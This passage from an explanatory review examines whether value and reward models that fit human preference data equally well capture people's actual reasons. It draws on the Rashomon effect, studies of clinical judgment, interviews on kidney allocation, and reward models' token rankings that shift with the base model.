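The contents of a Rashomon set depend on the class F. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers and found that much of the formal work fixes the class of models, the processed data or both, which leaves out choices that developers make earlier, such as which features to include. This omission is serious for value models because, if F contains only different weightings of a single feature list, all the near-best models will use that list. They might all put a large weight on "honesty" because they all received the same honesty score. Ganesh and colleagues propose a broader definition, on which two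 models belong to the same set if they perform about equally well on every measure the developer cares about, however the developer built them. A developer would have to try feature lists that omit honesty or score it differently to learn whether it is indispensable.

### Why noisy choices make the problem worse

Inconsistent choices bring the accuracies of rival models closer together. If chance flips a fraction ρ of the labels in a data set, a model with error L on the original labels has an expected error of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L, so the expected gap between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. Suppose people always chose the more complete reply, and a model based on completeness scored 100% on 200 pairs while one based on tone scored 95%. The completeness model would be right on all ten pairs where the two disagree, which would be very unlikely if the models were equally accurate (p = 0.002).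 If chance flipped one choice in five, the gap would be multiplied by 0.6 and shrink from five points to three. A rule that treats models within four points of the best as fitting equally well would exclude the tone model in the first case and include it in the second.

Semenova and colleagues tested the effect of noise on 12 data sets. They flipped up to 25% of the labels at random and used an algorithm that lists every near-best decision tree of limited depth. On average, the number of near-best trees rose as the noise increased, and on most of the data sets their predictions also became more varied. The researchers point out that the evidence linking noise to these effects comes mainly from experiments like this one, without tight mathematical bounds. Their results for classification also count each wrong prediction as one error, whereas the penalty used to fit Bradley–Terry models depends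 on how confident the wrong prediction was. The effect of noise is harder to work out for penalties of that sort.

Preference data are noisy for a model that uses one set of weights for everybody. Much of the disagreement between annotators reflects taste rather than random mistakes, but the model can't predict either, so they affect it in much the same way.

### Different predictions and different grounds

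Near-best models can make different predictions, or make the same predictions on different grounds. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured both in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 neural networks on standard tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. The networks within a pool differed only in one source of randomness, such as the starting weights or the order of the training data. The researchers counted the near-best networks and the inputs on which at least two of them disagreed. They also compared which parts of the input contributed most to the answer when two networks gave the same one, using four methods to estimate this.

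Random starting weights often produced a smaller Rashomon set (the set of near-best models) than the other sources, yet the networks in it tended to disagree more. On the tasks with tabular data, these networks also tended to share the fewest important features. So we can't reliably judge how different near-best models are by counting them, or whether they use the same evidence by checking if their predictions agree.

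The models based on completeness and tone make different predictions on only one pair of replies in twenty. In a data set where the more complete reply always sounded more confident, they would make identical predictions for different reasons, but a confident, incomplete reply would be enough to distinguish them. No reply would distinguish a model that uses kindness and candour from one that uses "sum" and "difference". Deleting words from a reply to see how its total changes wouldn't help, because the total would change by the same amount in both models. Evidence for one of these pairs of features over the other has to come from something besides people's overall choices.

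### What unlimited comparisons can recover

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data from the assumed process would determine it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the differences between total scores are identifiable. For example, if people pick A over B exactly 62.2% of the time, A's total score is 0.5 higher than B's. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes that this determines every score up to a constant added to all of them.

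That result depends on the assumption that people's reactions are equally variable for every reply. If some replies divide opinion more than others, comparisons don't determine both the average reaction to a reply and how much reactions vary. The same paper solves this with a different kind of label, which records whether a single reply meets a given standard of quality. Similarly, *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that once a model allows people's reactions to different options to be correlated, infinitely many versions of it give the same probabilities for every pair.

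Noise in people's choices can be useful when the data are unlimited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that perfectly consistent choices reveal the order of the options but not the sizes of the gaps between them. Noisy choices also reveal the sizes, because people choose the worse option more often when the gap is small. This works only if the noise has the form the model assumes and the analyst knows the exact choice probabilities for each pair. With 200 pairs, the builder in the example above gets little of this benefit and still has to cope with the noise.

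In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) study tasks that involve a series of actions, such as driving to a destination. A reward function gives points for each step, and people compare short stretches of behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the stretch with more total points. Knox and colleagues prove that under this assumption, even unlimited comparisons can fail to show which behaviour is best. In one example, a safe action earns 0, and a gamble is equally likely to gain points or lose 10. Someone who always prefers the better outcome will rank the gain first, the safe result second and the loss third, whether the gain is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking on average only if the gain is more than 10.

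Suppose one scoring rule subtracts a point for every step taken before reaching a goal, and another adds a point. The best plan is to reach the goal quickly under the first rule and never to reach it under the second. But if people only compare sequences with the same number of steps, switching rules changes both totals by the same amount. Both rules therefore fit their choices equally well, even if those choices aren't perfectly consistent.

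Knox and colleagues propose instead that people judge how far each stretch of behaviour falls short of the best available decisions, a quantity called regret. They prove that if people choose this way, unlimited comparisons recover a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. The regret model also predicted human choices better than the usual model in a simple delivery game. However, the theorem doesn't identify the features behind the behaviour. The pair kindness and candour defines the same reward function as the pair "sum" and "difference", so even recovering that function perfectly wouldn't show which pair is being used.

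### Extra information that identifies features

The difficulty largely disappears if someone fixes the list of features in advance. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) restates a classic result about models that add up a separate value for each feature. Under well-understood conditions, a full set of preferences determines how much value people attach to each level of each feature, apart from the choice of zero point and unit. A finite set of examples still fits infinitely many such models. The result also assumes that the features are already known, but they are in dispute here.

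Differences between people can supply some of the missing information. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that if annotators are varied enough, the factors behind their intended preferences can be separated from spurious ones, such as a response's length, without measuring the spurious factors. Every annotator has to respond to all the genuine factors, and no spurious factor may influence every annotator. Suppose one annotator responds to kindness, candour and length, and another to kindness, candour and the number of headings. The method would count the factors they share, kindness and candour, as genuine. If both annotators also liked a confident tone, it would count tone as genuine too. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem recovers the shared factors only up to an invertible transformation, so the sum and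 difference of kindness and candour would satisfy it as well as kindness and candour themselves.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) narrow the possibilities further by asking more specific questions. For each value on a named list, experts compare pairs of options on that value alone and grade how far apart they are. In the poem example, an expert on kindness would put A one point ahead, and an expert on candour would put B one point ahead. "Sum" gives both replies the same score, so it matches neither expert's answers, which rules out the mixture.

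Their first theorem applies to options connected by a chain of comparisons. If a model can represent the experts' scores and reproduces the graded comparisons as closely as possible, its scores for each value equal the experts' scores plus a constant. A second theorem shows that scores recovered this way preserve people's overall preferences if an overall preference is a weighted sum of the values. If the score for each value is also a weighted sum of p known properties of the options, then in the best case comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen options are enough to recover that score for every option. Both the named values and the grades contribute to these results. If experts said only which reply was kinder, and not by how much, the unit of kindness would remain arbitrary, and so would its weight relative to candour.

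In one test, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to simulated travellers, who chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to how much weight they gave to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The algorithm learned the scores for the three values almost perfectly from graded comparisons. It then inferred each traveller's weights from their routes. One traveller's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the algorithm estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. The estimated weights still reproduced the traveller's routes, because faster roads also tend to use less fuel. Someone who read the weights would have wrongly concluded that this traveller cared somewhat about sustainability.

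The theorems also assume that an earlier study has produced the right list of values and that everyone understands their names in roughly the same way. If the experts on honesty respond to a confident tone, the method will recover confident tone very accurately but label it "honesty". Value-by-value labels can therefore settle which of several equivalent feature sets matches the experts' concepts, but they don't show that people have those concepts in mind when they choose.

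### Does simplicity break the tie?

Builders often prefer the model with fewer features or more zero weights. Such models are easier to read and check for mistakes, but it is less clear that they are more likely to have the right features.

With a single set of weights, preferring the feature set with the most zero weights gives an absurd result. For example, we could define "appeal" as 1.0 × kindness + 0.5 × candour, give it a weight of 1, and keep candour as a second feature with a weight of 0. This feature set is equivalent to the original and needs only one non-zero weight, but "people prefer replies with more appeal" explains nothing. Every value model has an equivalent like this, in which the total score is the only feature with a non-zero weight. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Movva and colleagues used, avoids this because it finds features that describe each text compactly. But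 those features may not be the ones people respond to, which could be mixtures of them.

The argument for sparsity is stronger when the data cover many people with different weights. Suppose some people care only about kindness, with weights of 1 and 0, and others only about candour, with weights of 0 and 1. In terms of "sum" and "difference", the first group's weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the second group's are 0.5 and −0.5. Anyone who prefers the second description has to accept as a coincidence that everyone's two weights are the same size, whereas on the first description each person ignores one feature. This pattern is a good reason to prefer kindness and candour, and it would not have appeared if most people had cared about both features in varying proportions.

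Real preference data may not contain patterns like this. Eldagla and colleagues fitted individual weights for 200 people in the Community Alignment data set, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Removing the individual part of the weights changed held-out accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the margin of error. In artificial data with strongly opposed tastes, the method found the differences, and a person's own weights predicted their choices about 40 percentage points better than another person's did. The researchers caution that weaker preferences, or ones that their model represents badly, could still exist. But if individual differences are too small to improve predictions, they are probably also too small to show which features people use.

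An assumption that selects among equally well-fitting features can also be wrong about people. LoRe, an earlier method for the same task, requires each person's weights to be zero or positive and to add up to one, which rules out many mixtures of features. With a single shared feature, it also can't represent one person disliking what another likes. On the artificial data, LoRe with one feature was 50.9% accurate, close to guessing, while the version by Eldagla and colleagues, which allows negative weights, reached 89.0%.

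Noise may also favor simple models. When labels are noisy, a complicated model is more likely to learn chance patterns in the training data, so analysts who check their models on held-out data tend to move to simpler ones. Rudin and colleagues point out that analysts would have to do this even if a complicated process had produced the data. The success of a short list of values is therefore weak evidence that people have few values.

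Several simple models may also fit the same data about equally well. On the credit data, Rudin and colleagues report a decision tree with seven end points and a scoring system that adds up points for 11 features. Both are easy to read and about 72% accurate. The tree relies entirely on combinations of features, while the scoring system uses none. An analyst who wanted to know whether the features act together or separately would reach opposite conclusions depending on which model they examined.

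## Does a model that predicts people's choices use their reasons?

Two people can use the same facts about kidney patients, agree every time about who should get the kidney, and still decide in different ways. Suppose one of them works down a list. She prefers a patient with dependents, breaks ties by who would gain more decades of life, and breaks any remaining ties by who has waited longer. The other person adds up points, with 100 for having any dependents, 10 for each decade gained and 1 for each year of waiting. If the gains run from one to three decades and nobody has waited more than nine years, the two never disagree, because advantages lower on the list never add up to enough points to outweigh one higher up. A model fitted to their choices would be the same for both, even though the 
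second person weighs all three factors every time and the first usually stops early.

### A formula for someone's judgment

Psychologists met this problem when they studied how clinicians judge patients from test scores and symptoms. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) proposed describing each clinician with a formula. The simplest version is a weighted sum of the numbers the clinician sees. It resembles a value model's total, but it is fitted to ratings rather than choices.

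Hoffman took "mental process" to mean the relationship between the information a clinician receives and the judgment the clinician makes, because anyone can test claims about that relationship. He also considered private experience, but nobody could check claims about it, and events in the brain, but the instruments of the time showed little about thinking. On his definition, a formula that predicts the judgments well is an adequate description of the process even if it resembles nothing inside the clinician's head, although Hoffman also wanted it to be simple, general and testable.

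The word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures, which optical tests can distinguish. A paramorphic model is like the formula. It predicts judgments without necessarily reproducing the process that made them. Hoffman gives the example of a judge whose ratings match X + Y. The square root of X² + Y² + 2XY predicts the ratings equally well, because it equals X + Y when the sum is positive. Hoffman writes that even with perfect prediction, nobody could conclude that they had discovered the mental process.

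Hoffman was therefore claiming less than a builder who takes a good fit to show what people had in mind.

### Weights on things nobody considered

A model's weights can mislead even about which facts a person took into account. Hoffman borrows an example from a statistics textbook. One predictor correlates at 0.400 with a judge's ratings, another has a correlation of 0 with the ratings, and the two predictors correlate at 0.707 with each other. With all scores put on a common scale, the best-fitting weights are:

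β₁ = (0.400 − 0 × 0.707) / (1 − 0.707²) = 0.800

β₂ = (0 − 0.400 × 0.707) / (1 − 0.707²) = −0.566

The predictor that is unrelated to the ratings gets a large negative weight. Statisticians call it a suppressor because it cancels an irrelevant part of the other predictor.

The same thing could happen in a value model. Suppose people rate replies by their substance and pay no attention to padding. The builder has a "detail" score, which mixes substance and padding equally, and a separate padding score. If substance and padding are unrelated, and the ratings correlate at 0.566 with substance, the three correlations among ratings, detail and padding match those in Hoffman's example. The model subtracts padding from detail because that leaves substance. A builder who read the weights as preferences would wrongly conclude that people dislike padding.

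The weight would be the same if the judge had never had access to the second predictor. Hoffman points out that someone could add arbitrary predictors after the judge had finished, and that some of them might get sizeable weights. Testing on held-out data wouldn't catch this, because the padding score does improve predictions for new replies, raising the correlation between the model's output and the ratings from 0.400 to 0.566 in this example.

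Hoffman's remedy was to report "relative weights". A predictor's relative weight is its ordinary weight times its correlation with the judgments, divided by the squared correlation between the model's output and the judgments. In the example, the relative weights are 1.000 for "detail" and 0.000 for the suppressor. The suppressor no longer looks important, but "detail" now has all the relative weight even though half of what it measures is padding.

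The remedy also needs accurate scores. Hoffman imagines a judge who estimates pupils' intelligence from their high school ratings and ignores their fathers' IQs, which are closely related to the ratings. The father's IQ correctly gets a relative weight of zero, as long as the model contains the rating the judge saw. This was a safe assumption for Hoffman's judges, who worked from printed profiles, but scores for honesty or kindness are usually estimates. Suppose the rating the judge saw correlates at 0.8 with the judgments and 0.6 with the father's IQ, and the model has only a noisy copy of that rating, which correlates with it at 0.9. The father's IQ then gets about 12% of the relative weight, although the judge ignored it.

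### Why crude weights predict well

A model can also predict well with weights that were not fitted to any data. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of choosing weights. The table gives the correlation between predictions and actual outcomes in four of its examples.

| Outcome to predict | Human judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new data |
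|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

A "model of the judge" is a weighted sum fitted to one judge's predictions and then used in the judge's place. In all four cases, these models did better on average than the judges themselves. Several researchers, including Dawes, had explained this by saying that the model captures the judge's underlying policy without the judge's inconsistency. That explanation sounds plausible, and people say something similar about value models.

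Dawes and Corrigan tested the explanation by building 10,000 models for each example with random weights, fixing only the signs so that each predictor pointed in the sensible direction. On average, the random models did about as well as the models of the judges, and in some cases better. So the success of the judges' models was no evidence that their weights reflected any expertise beyond knowing which direction was good. Researchers rarely build rival models like these to check whether they predict badly.

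Dawes attributes this to a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give nearly the same output. Even X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, and the correlation is higher when X and Y are positively correlated.

The same arithmetic applies to pairs of replies. Suppose people weight kindness twice as heavily as candour, with enough random variation in their choices that a model with the correct weights would predict 80% of them. Suppose also that the differences between replies in kindness and candour are unrelated and equally spread out, and that these differences and the random variation are normally distributed. A model with equal weights would then predict about 78% of choices, and one with the weights reversed would predict about 72%. Accuracy can therefore reveal a large mistake about importance fairly well, but the claim that kindness matters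 "twice as much" as candour needs much more support than a good accuracy score.

Dawes's results carry over only partly to models of preferences. The table covers predictions of outcomes such as grades, not preferences. Equal weights beat fitted ones partly because the samples were small, and Dawes suggests having at least 15 or 20 observations per predictor before expecting fitted weights to do better. AI companies have far more data than that. Crude weights also work only with well-chosen predictors, and Dawes credits people with being good at choosing them. So these results give more reason to doubt a model's weights than its list of features.

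The flat maximum is also a reason not to dismiss a person's account of how they judge just because a weighted sum predicts their judgments better. One of Hoffman's judges, Psychologist D, rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and described a complicated method, in which some scores mattered only in pairs and most mattered only when extreme. A formula built to follow this description correlated at 0.88 with D's ratings, while a weighted sum reached 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think they are more complex than they are, but warned against generalising from one case. D may have been adding up scores, but the formula was only one way of putting D's description into mathematics, and, as Dawes notes, a weighted sum can work well even when the true relationships aren't straight lines.

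### Models that allow for rules of thumb

Newer methods let researchers fit a model that can represent the rules people describe and check whether it predicts better. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, did this with the kidney dilemmas that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. Study One had 15 participants, who gave about 383 usable answers each, and Study Two had 40, with about 330 each. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person, training it on 70% of the person's choices and testing it on the other 30%, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

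Their model first edits each feature, which can mean ignoring it, applying a threshold or counting each further unit for less. For example, it can count one dependent and two dependents the same. It then adds up the edited values for each patient and compares the totals. One feature can also change how the model edits the others, so life gained might count only for patients without dependents. The ordinary logistic model skips the editing and gives every extra unit of a feature the same weight.

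The table shows average accuracy, including results for five simulated judges. The model the paper calls "Bradley–Terry" uses a small neural network to score each patient, so the logistic model is the one that matches the linear formula most value models use.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
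| Bradley–Terry with neural scoring | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Standard neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sum of a separate curve for each feature | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

In Study One, accuracy gives no reason to prefer thresholds to straight lines, or either of them to a neural network. These participants may not have used thresholds, or thresholds may seldom have affected their answers. Each feature had only three values, so a choice between a patient with one dependent and a patient with two came up in roughly two pairs out of nine, and the other features often settled those pairs anyway. In Study Two, the two-stage model was one point more accurate than the logistic model, but accuracy typically varied by about five points from person to person.

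The researchers examine a Study One participant called P4, who was harder to predict than most. The two-stage model was 78% accurate, the logistic model 76% and the decision tree 70%. Dependents and alcohol were the most important factors in all three. According to the two-stage model, P4 also mostly ignored past crimes, cared much more about the difference between no dependents and one than between one and two, and considered life gained only when a patient had no dependents. The logistic model also showed that P4 mostly ignored past crimes, but it couldn't represent the other two patterns. The tree showed those two patterns but not the indifference to crimes.

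The accounts differ, for example, when two patients each have a child and one would live a decade longer after the transplant. On the two-stage account, P4 ignores the extra decade, whereas on the logistic account P4 gives it the same weight as if both patients were childless. The two models are close enough in accuracy to belong to the same Rashomon set with a margin of two percentage points. If P4 answered about as many questions as the average participant, two points amount to two or three choices in each test set.

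### Judges whose rules are known

Nobody knows how P4 actually made decisions, so Cousins and colleagues also created artificial decision-makers with known rules and generated 1,000 choices from each. One of these, DM1, gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each who has waited more than six years. It then adds random noise to the difference in points. Others apply a list of priorities in order or count how many features favour each patient.

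Here the form of the model mattered. The two-stage model averaged 89% and the logistic model 85%. For DM1 alone, they scored 76% and 74%, but the fitted two-stage model also showed the jumps at one dependent and after six years, which would have been hard to read off the logistic weights. So fit can sometimes favour the truer form. But the conditions helped, because each simulated judge supplied 700 training choices, compared with an average of about 230 to 270 for the real participants, and the researchers had chosen rules of the kind their model was designed to represent.

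The neural network and the sum of curves also beat the logistic model, with accuracies of 87% and 88%. These results suggest that straight lines were wrong for these judges, but they hardly distinguish between the models that allow something else, so they don't establish that the best-fitting model has the right rules. That model, the two-stage model, can't reproduce all of DM1's rules. DM1 gives one point to whoever gains more life, however large the gap. Cousins and colleagues score each patient separately and then subtract, so if a gap of one year is always worth one point, a gap of two years has to be worth two. Their model is therefore still partly paramorphic, even though it is closer to the truth than its rivals.

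### What people say when asked

Researchers can also learn about people's reasons by asking them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined sitting on a hospital committee that sets the rules for allocating kidneys. The participants discussed which facts about patients should matter, then talked through three choices, each between two patients.

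Half of them described thresholds or other rules that a straight line can't represent. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because losing a parent is terrible for one child or for two, and weighing one against the other seemed wrong. For several, waiting time began to matter at about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Some people decided hard cases on a single feature, and others gave each patient points. One gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar, so no fixed weight would describe that person's choices.

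The interviews also revealed differences that no rule over these features would show. People who agreed that waiting time should count gave different reasons for it. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some thought about how much the patient had already suffered, and some thought it fair to serve people in order. Some participants counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, while others thought patients should be held responsible for their drinking. A value model could give both groups the same negative weight on alcohol. They would probably disagree about a patient who had been sober for ten years, since the risk to the kidney would have fallen but the past would be the same. If "reasons" means considerations like these, a model can have the right features, weights and thresholds and still not include people's reasons.

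A fixed model is also a poor fit for people who are still making up their minds. Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Many said their own strategy was closest to weighing features against one another, but they could give only a rough order of importance, not precise weights.

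### Can people report their own reasons?

One objection is that people may not know why they chose as they did. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people are largely unaware of the processes behind their choices and explain those choices afterwards with plausible guesses. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that what their participants reported may differ from what influenced their choices. Some participants also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

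Recent evidence on this is mixed. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had people make 14 choices, each among three imaginary high schools, and then say how much weight they had given each of seven attributes. Across four studies, the stated weights had average correlations of only 0.34 to 0.54 with weights fitted to the choices. The match was about as close for parents of high school-aged children as for a general sample. The two sets of weights implied different choices 16–21% of the time. Some of the mismatch came from the method, since even simulated choosers who followed their stated weights perfectly reached a correlation of only about 0.79 in the first study, but real people were still well below that.

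Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much more self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine attributes for each option. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts. The stated weights correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes.

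The two papers' findings conflict less than these numbers suggest, because the papers calculate the correlations differently. Morris and colleagues compare the attributes within one person, so participants score well if they know that, say, size mattered more to them than the kitchen did. Cash and Oppenheimer take one attribute at a time and test whether the people who claim to weight it most heavily actually do. This is harder for participants, because they can't see how much weight other people give it. The film and home participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, and about half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without the participants who relied on a single attribute, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82.

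Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person for guessing the weights and shortcuts correctly. The outsiders' guesses were less accurate than the participants' own reports, and their average correlation with the fitted weights was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. This may be the most useful result for builders of value models, because it suggests that the participants knew something about their own decisions that others couldn't easily infer from watching them. Asking people can therefore add information to a record of what they chose.

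People were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Only 35–47% named the best-fitting method exactly, compared with about one in six expected from guessing. This is some reason to trust the kidney interviews more about which facts mattered than about the exact rule a person followed. People may also find it harder to be honest about moral choices than about choices of films, because some reasons are embarrassing.

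All of these studies check what people say against a model fitted to their choices, but it is unclear whether such a model captures how people decide. If someone describes a threshold and the model allows only linear effects, the mismatch may be due to an error in the model. Morris and colleagues argue that this happened in earlier research, which assumed that everyone used a full weighted sum. In their own data, that model fitted best for only about 40% of participants. A person's report and a fitted model are both imperfect measures of how the person decided, and they are most convincing when they agree.

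Nobody can yet compare a model of one person's kidney decisions with that person's own account of them. The interviewees made three choices each, far too few to fit a model. Cousins and colleagues had hundreds of choices from P4 and three models of those choices, but no account from P4.

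## Do reward models with similar accuracy reward the same things?

The models of P4's kidney decisions used a list of features that anyone could read. A reward model has no such list, so researchers have to infer what it rewards from its scores. If two reward models are about equally accurate but reward noticeably different things, they can't both have learned exactly what people value, and we can't tell from their accuracy which one came closer.

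### Scoring every possible one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced exhaustive token search. A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, such as a short word, part of a longer word, a fragment of computer code or an emoji. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", gave a reward model each token in its vocabulary as an answer, and sorted the tokens by score. Because they tested the whole vocabulary, which has about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model, they didn't have to guess in advance which words would matter.

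They applied the method to ten reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference comparisons. Four of the ten had a base model (the language model that the developer started from) from Google's Gemma family, and the other six had one from Meta's Llama family.

One developer trained two of the ten on the same preferences. The Llama version gives its highest score to "freedom", with "imagination", "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top. The Gemma version gives its highest score to "love", followed by words such as "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The Gemma version gives its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama version gives its lowest mostly to broken fragments of code. Both give very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that these words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe replies that annotators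 rejected. If so, the models learned to penalise words that merely appeared alongside what people disliked.

This pair is the most striking case and isn't typical. Of the ten models, eight put some form of "love" first, one put "life" first, and one put "freedom" first. Across the whole vocabulary, every pair of models agreed to some extent, but the amount of agreement varied a lot. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base model accounts for about 27% of the variance in these ranking differences.

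That figure is for the base model considered alone. When the 2025 analysis also included how close two models were on the RewardBench leaderboard, leaderboard position explained far more (a coefficient of 0.69, against 0.05 for the base model). This is some evidence that similarly accurate models reward similar things. However, the effects of accuracy and base model are hard to separate because the sample has only ten models and the two factors overlap. The three large Gemma models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, the Llama models ranked between 10th and 20th, and any two models in adjacent positions had the same kind of base model.

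### How equal are the accuracies?

The developer's model card, *GRM Gemma2 2B sftreg*, gives RewardBench scores for the "freedom" and "love" models:

| Type of comparison | Llama version ("freedom") | Gemma version ("love") |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 91.6 | 93.0 |
| Harder chat | 84.9 | 77.2 |
| Safety | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 94.6 | 91.2 |
| Average | 90.9 | 88.4 |

The two models' averages differ by 2.5 points, mostly because of the harder chat comparisons. The Llama version is also larger, with 3 billion parameters to the Gemma version's 2 billion. The Gemma version ranked lowest of the ten on the leaderboard. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), the best models on this benchmark reach 94%, so all ten probably fall within about six points of one another.

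Two models with scores this close can still disagree fairly often. If the benchmark were a single pool of comparisons, the two models would be wrong on 9.1% and 11.6% of them. They would disagree on 2.5% of comparisons if the worse model also made every mistake the better one made, but on 20.7% if they shared no mistakes.

Reward models can also differ in ways that don't affect their benchmark accuracy. *Discretizing Reward Models* argues that reward models can be good at telling good responses from bad ones and still give different scores to equally good responses. For example, "freedom" and "love" are both reasonable answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. A benchmark has no correct label for that comparison, so a model can score either one much higher without losing accuracy.

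### Ten models and 54 questions

One question is weak evidence for a claim about values, so the 2026 study used 54. Half asked for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst, with small changes of wording. The researchers used word lists that psychologists had compiled to measure two broad concerns in people's language, rather than picking out interesting words by eye. "Agency" covers achieving one's own goals, with words such as "success" and "skills". "Communion" covers relationships with others, with words such as "friends" and "love".

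On the positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. A model that simply gave high scores to the word "love" would not show this reversal, because it would also rank "love" highly as the worst thing in the world.

The differences had effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. The two groups of scores therefore overlapped a lot. If both groups followed bell curves with equal spread, a random score from the higher group would exceed a random score from the lower group about 61% of the time. Even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, averaging 3.67 and 2.33, while the Gemma models averaged 5 and 0.

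The researchers also tested a list of words for five moral concerns. On the positive questions, the Llama models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than the Gemma models did, while the Gemma models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. Those three results may therefore reflect how highly a model scores certain words as answers to either kind of question, so they are weaker evidence about values than the results for agency and communion.

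Christian and colleagues found the same split in the base models, before any reward training, when they compared the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to the words on the agency and communion lists. They also compared seven Llama models with three Gemma models on the "greatest thing" question, scoring how much more the Llama model in each pair favoured a word than the Gemma model did. The score was higher for "freedom" than for "love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap tended to grow with the size of the models.

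### Can more preference data remove the difference?

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base models, so the researchers also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), and used the same comparisons, Bradley–Terry training and settings for both.

In the first experiment, each model learned from about 77,000 comparisons. The gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed during roughly the first third of training, as the Gemma model began to give higher scores to agency words such as "choice" and the Llama model to communion words such as "families". After that, the rankings settled and the gap stopped narrowing. The preferences therefore contained some information about these values, but training on them only partly closed the gap.

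In the second experiment, the researchers varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000, using a different collection. The gap shrank as the data increased and had mostly disappeared at around 100,000 comparisons. This result alone might suggest that the base model's influence is a problem of small data sets.

Two further results count against that conclusion. The researchers repeated the training with Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, which leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma. Its difference from the Llama model didn't narrow during training and remained with the largest data set. The "freedom" and "love" models also still differed strikingly in how they ranked agency and communion words, even though their developer had used more than 630,000 comparisons. But the developer had also added a term to the training objective, called a regulariser, to preserve the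 base model's ability to generate text, and this may have preserved its leanings as well. Because that pair differs from the others in both training method and amount of data, it can't show that 630,000 comparisons would be too few under ordinary training.

These experiments are good evidence that the base model affects what a reward model rewards, because the researchers held everything else constant. They are weaker evidence that models with equal accuracy reward different things, because the paper gives no accuracies for the models the researchers trained. The "freedom" and "love" models have published accuracies, but only one such pair was examined closely, and the two models aren't perfectly matched. The two kinds of evidence are fairly consistent, but no single experiment provides both.

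A plausible explanation is that the comparisons only partly determine what a reward model learns, and the base model determines the rest. Many settings of a large network fit the same comparisons about equally well, and training tends to find one near where it started. Reward models trained from different base models can therefore end up in different parts of the same Rashomon set.

### Are one-word answers a fair test?

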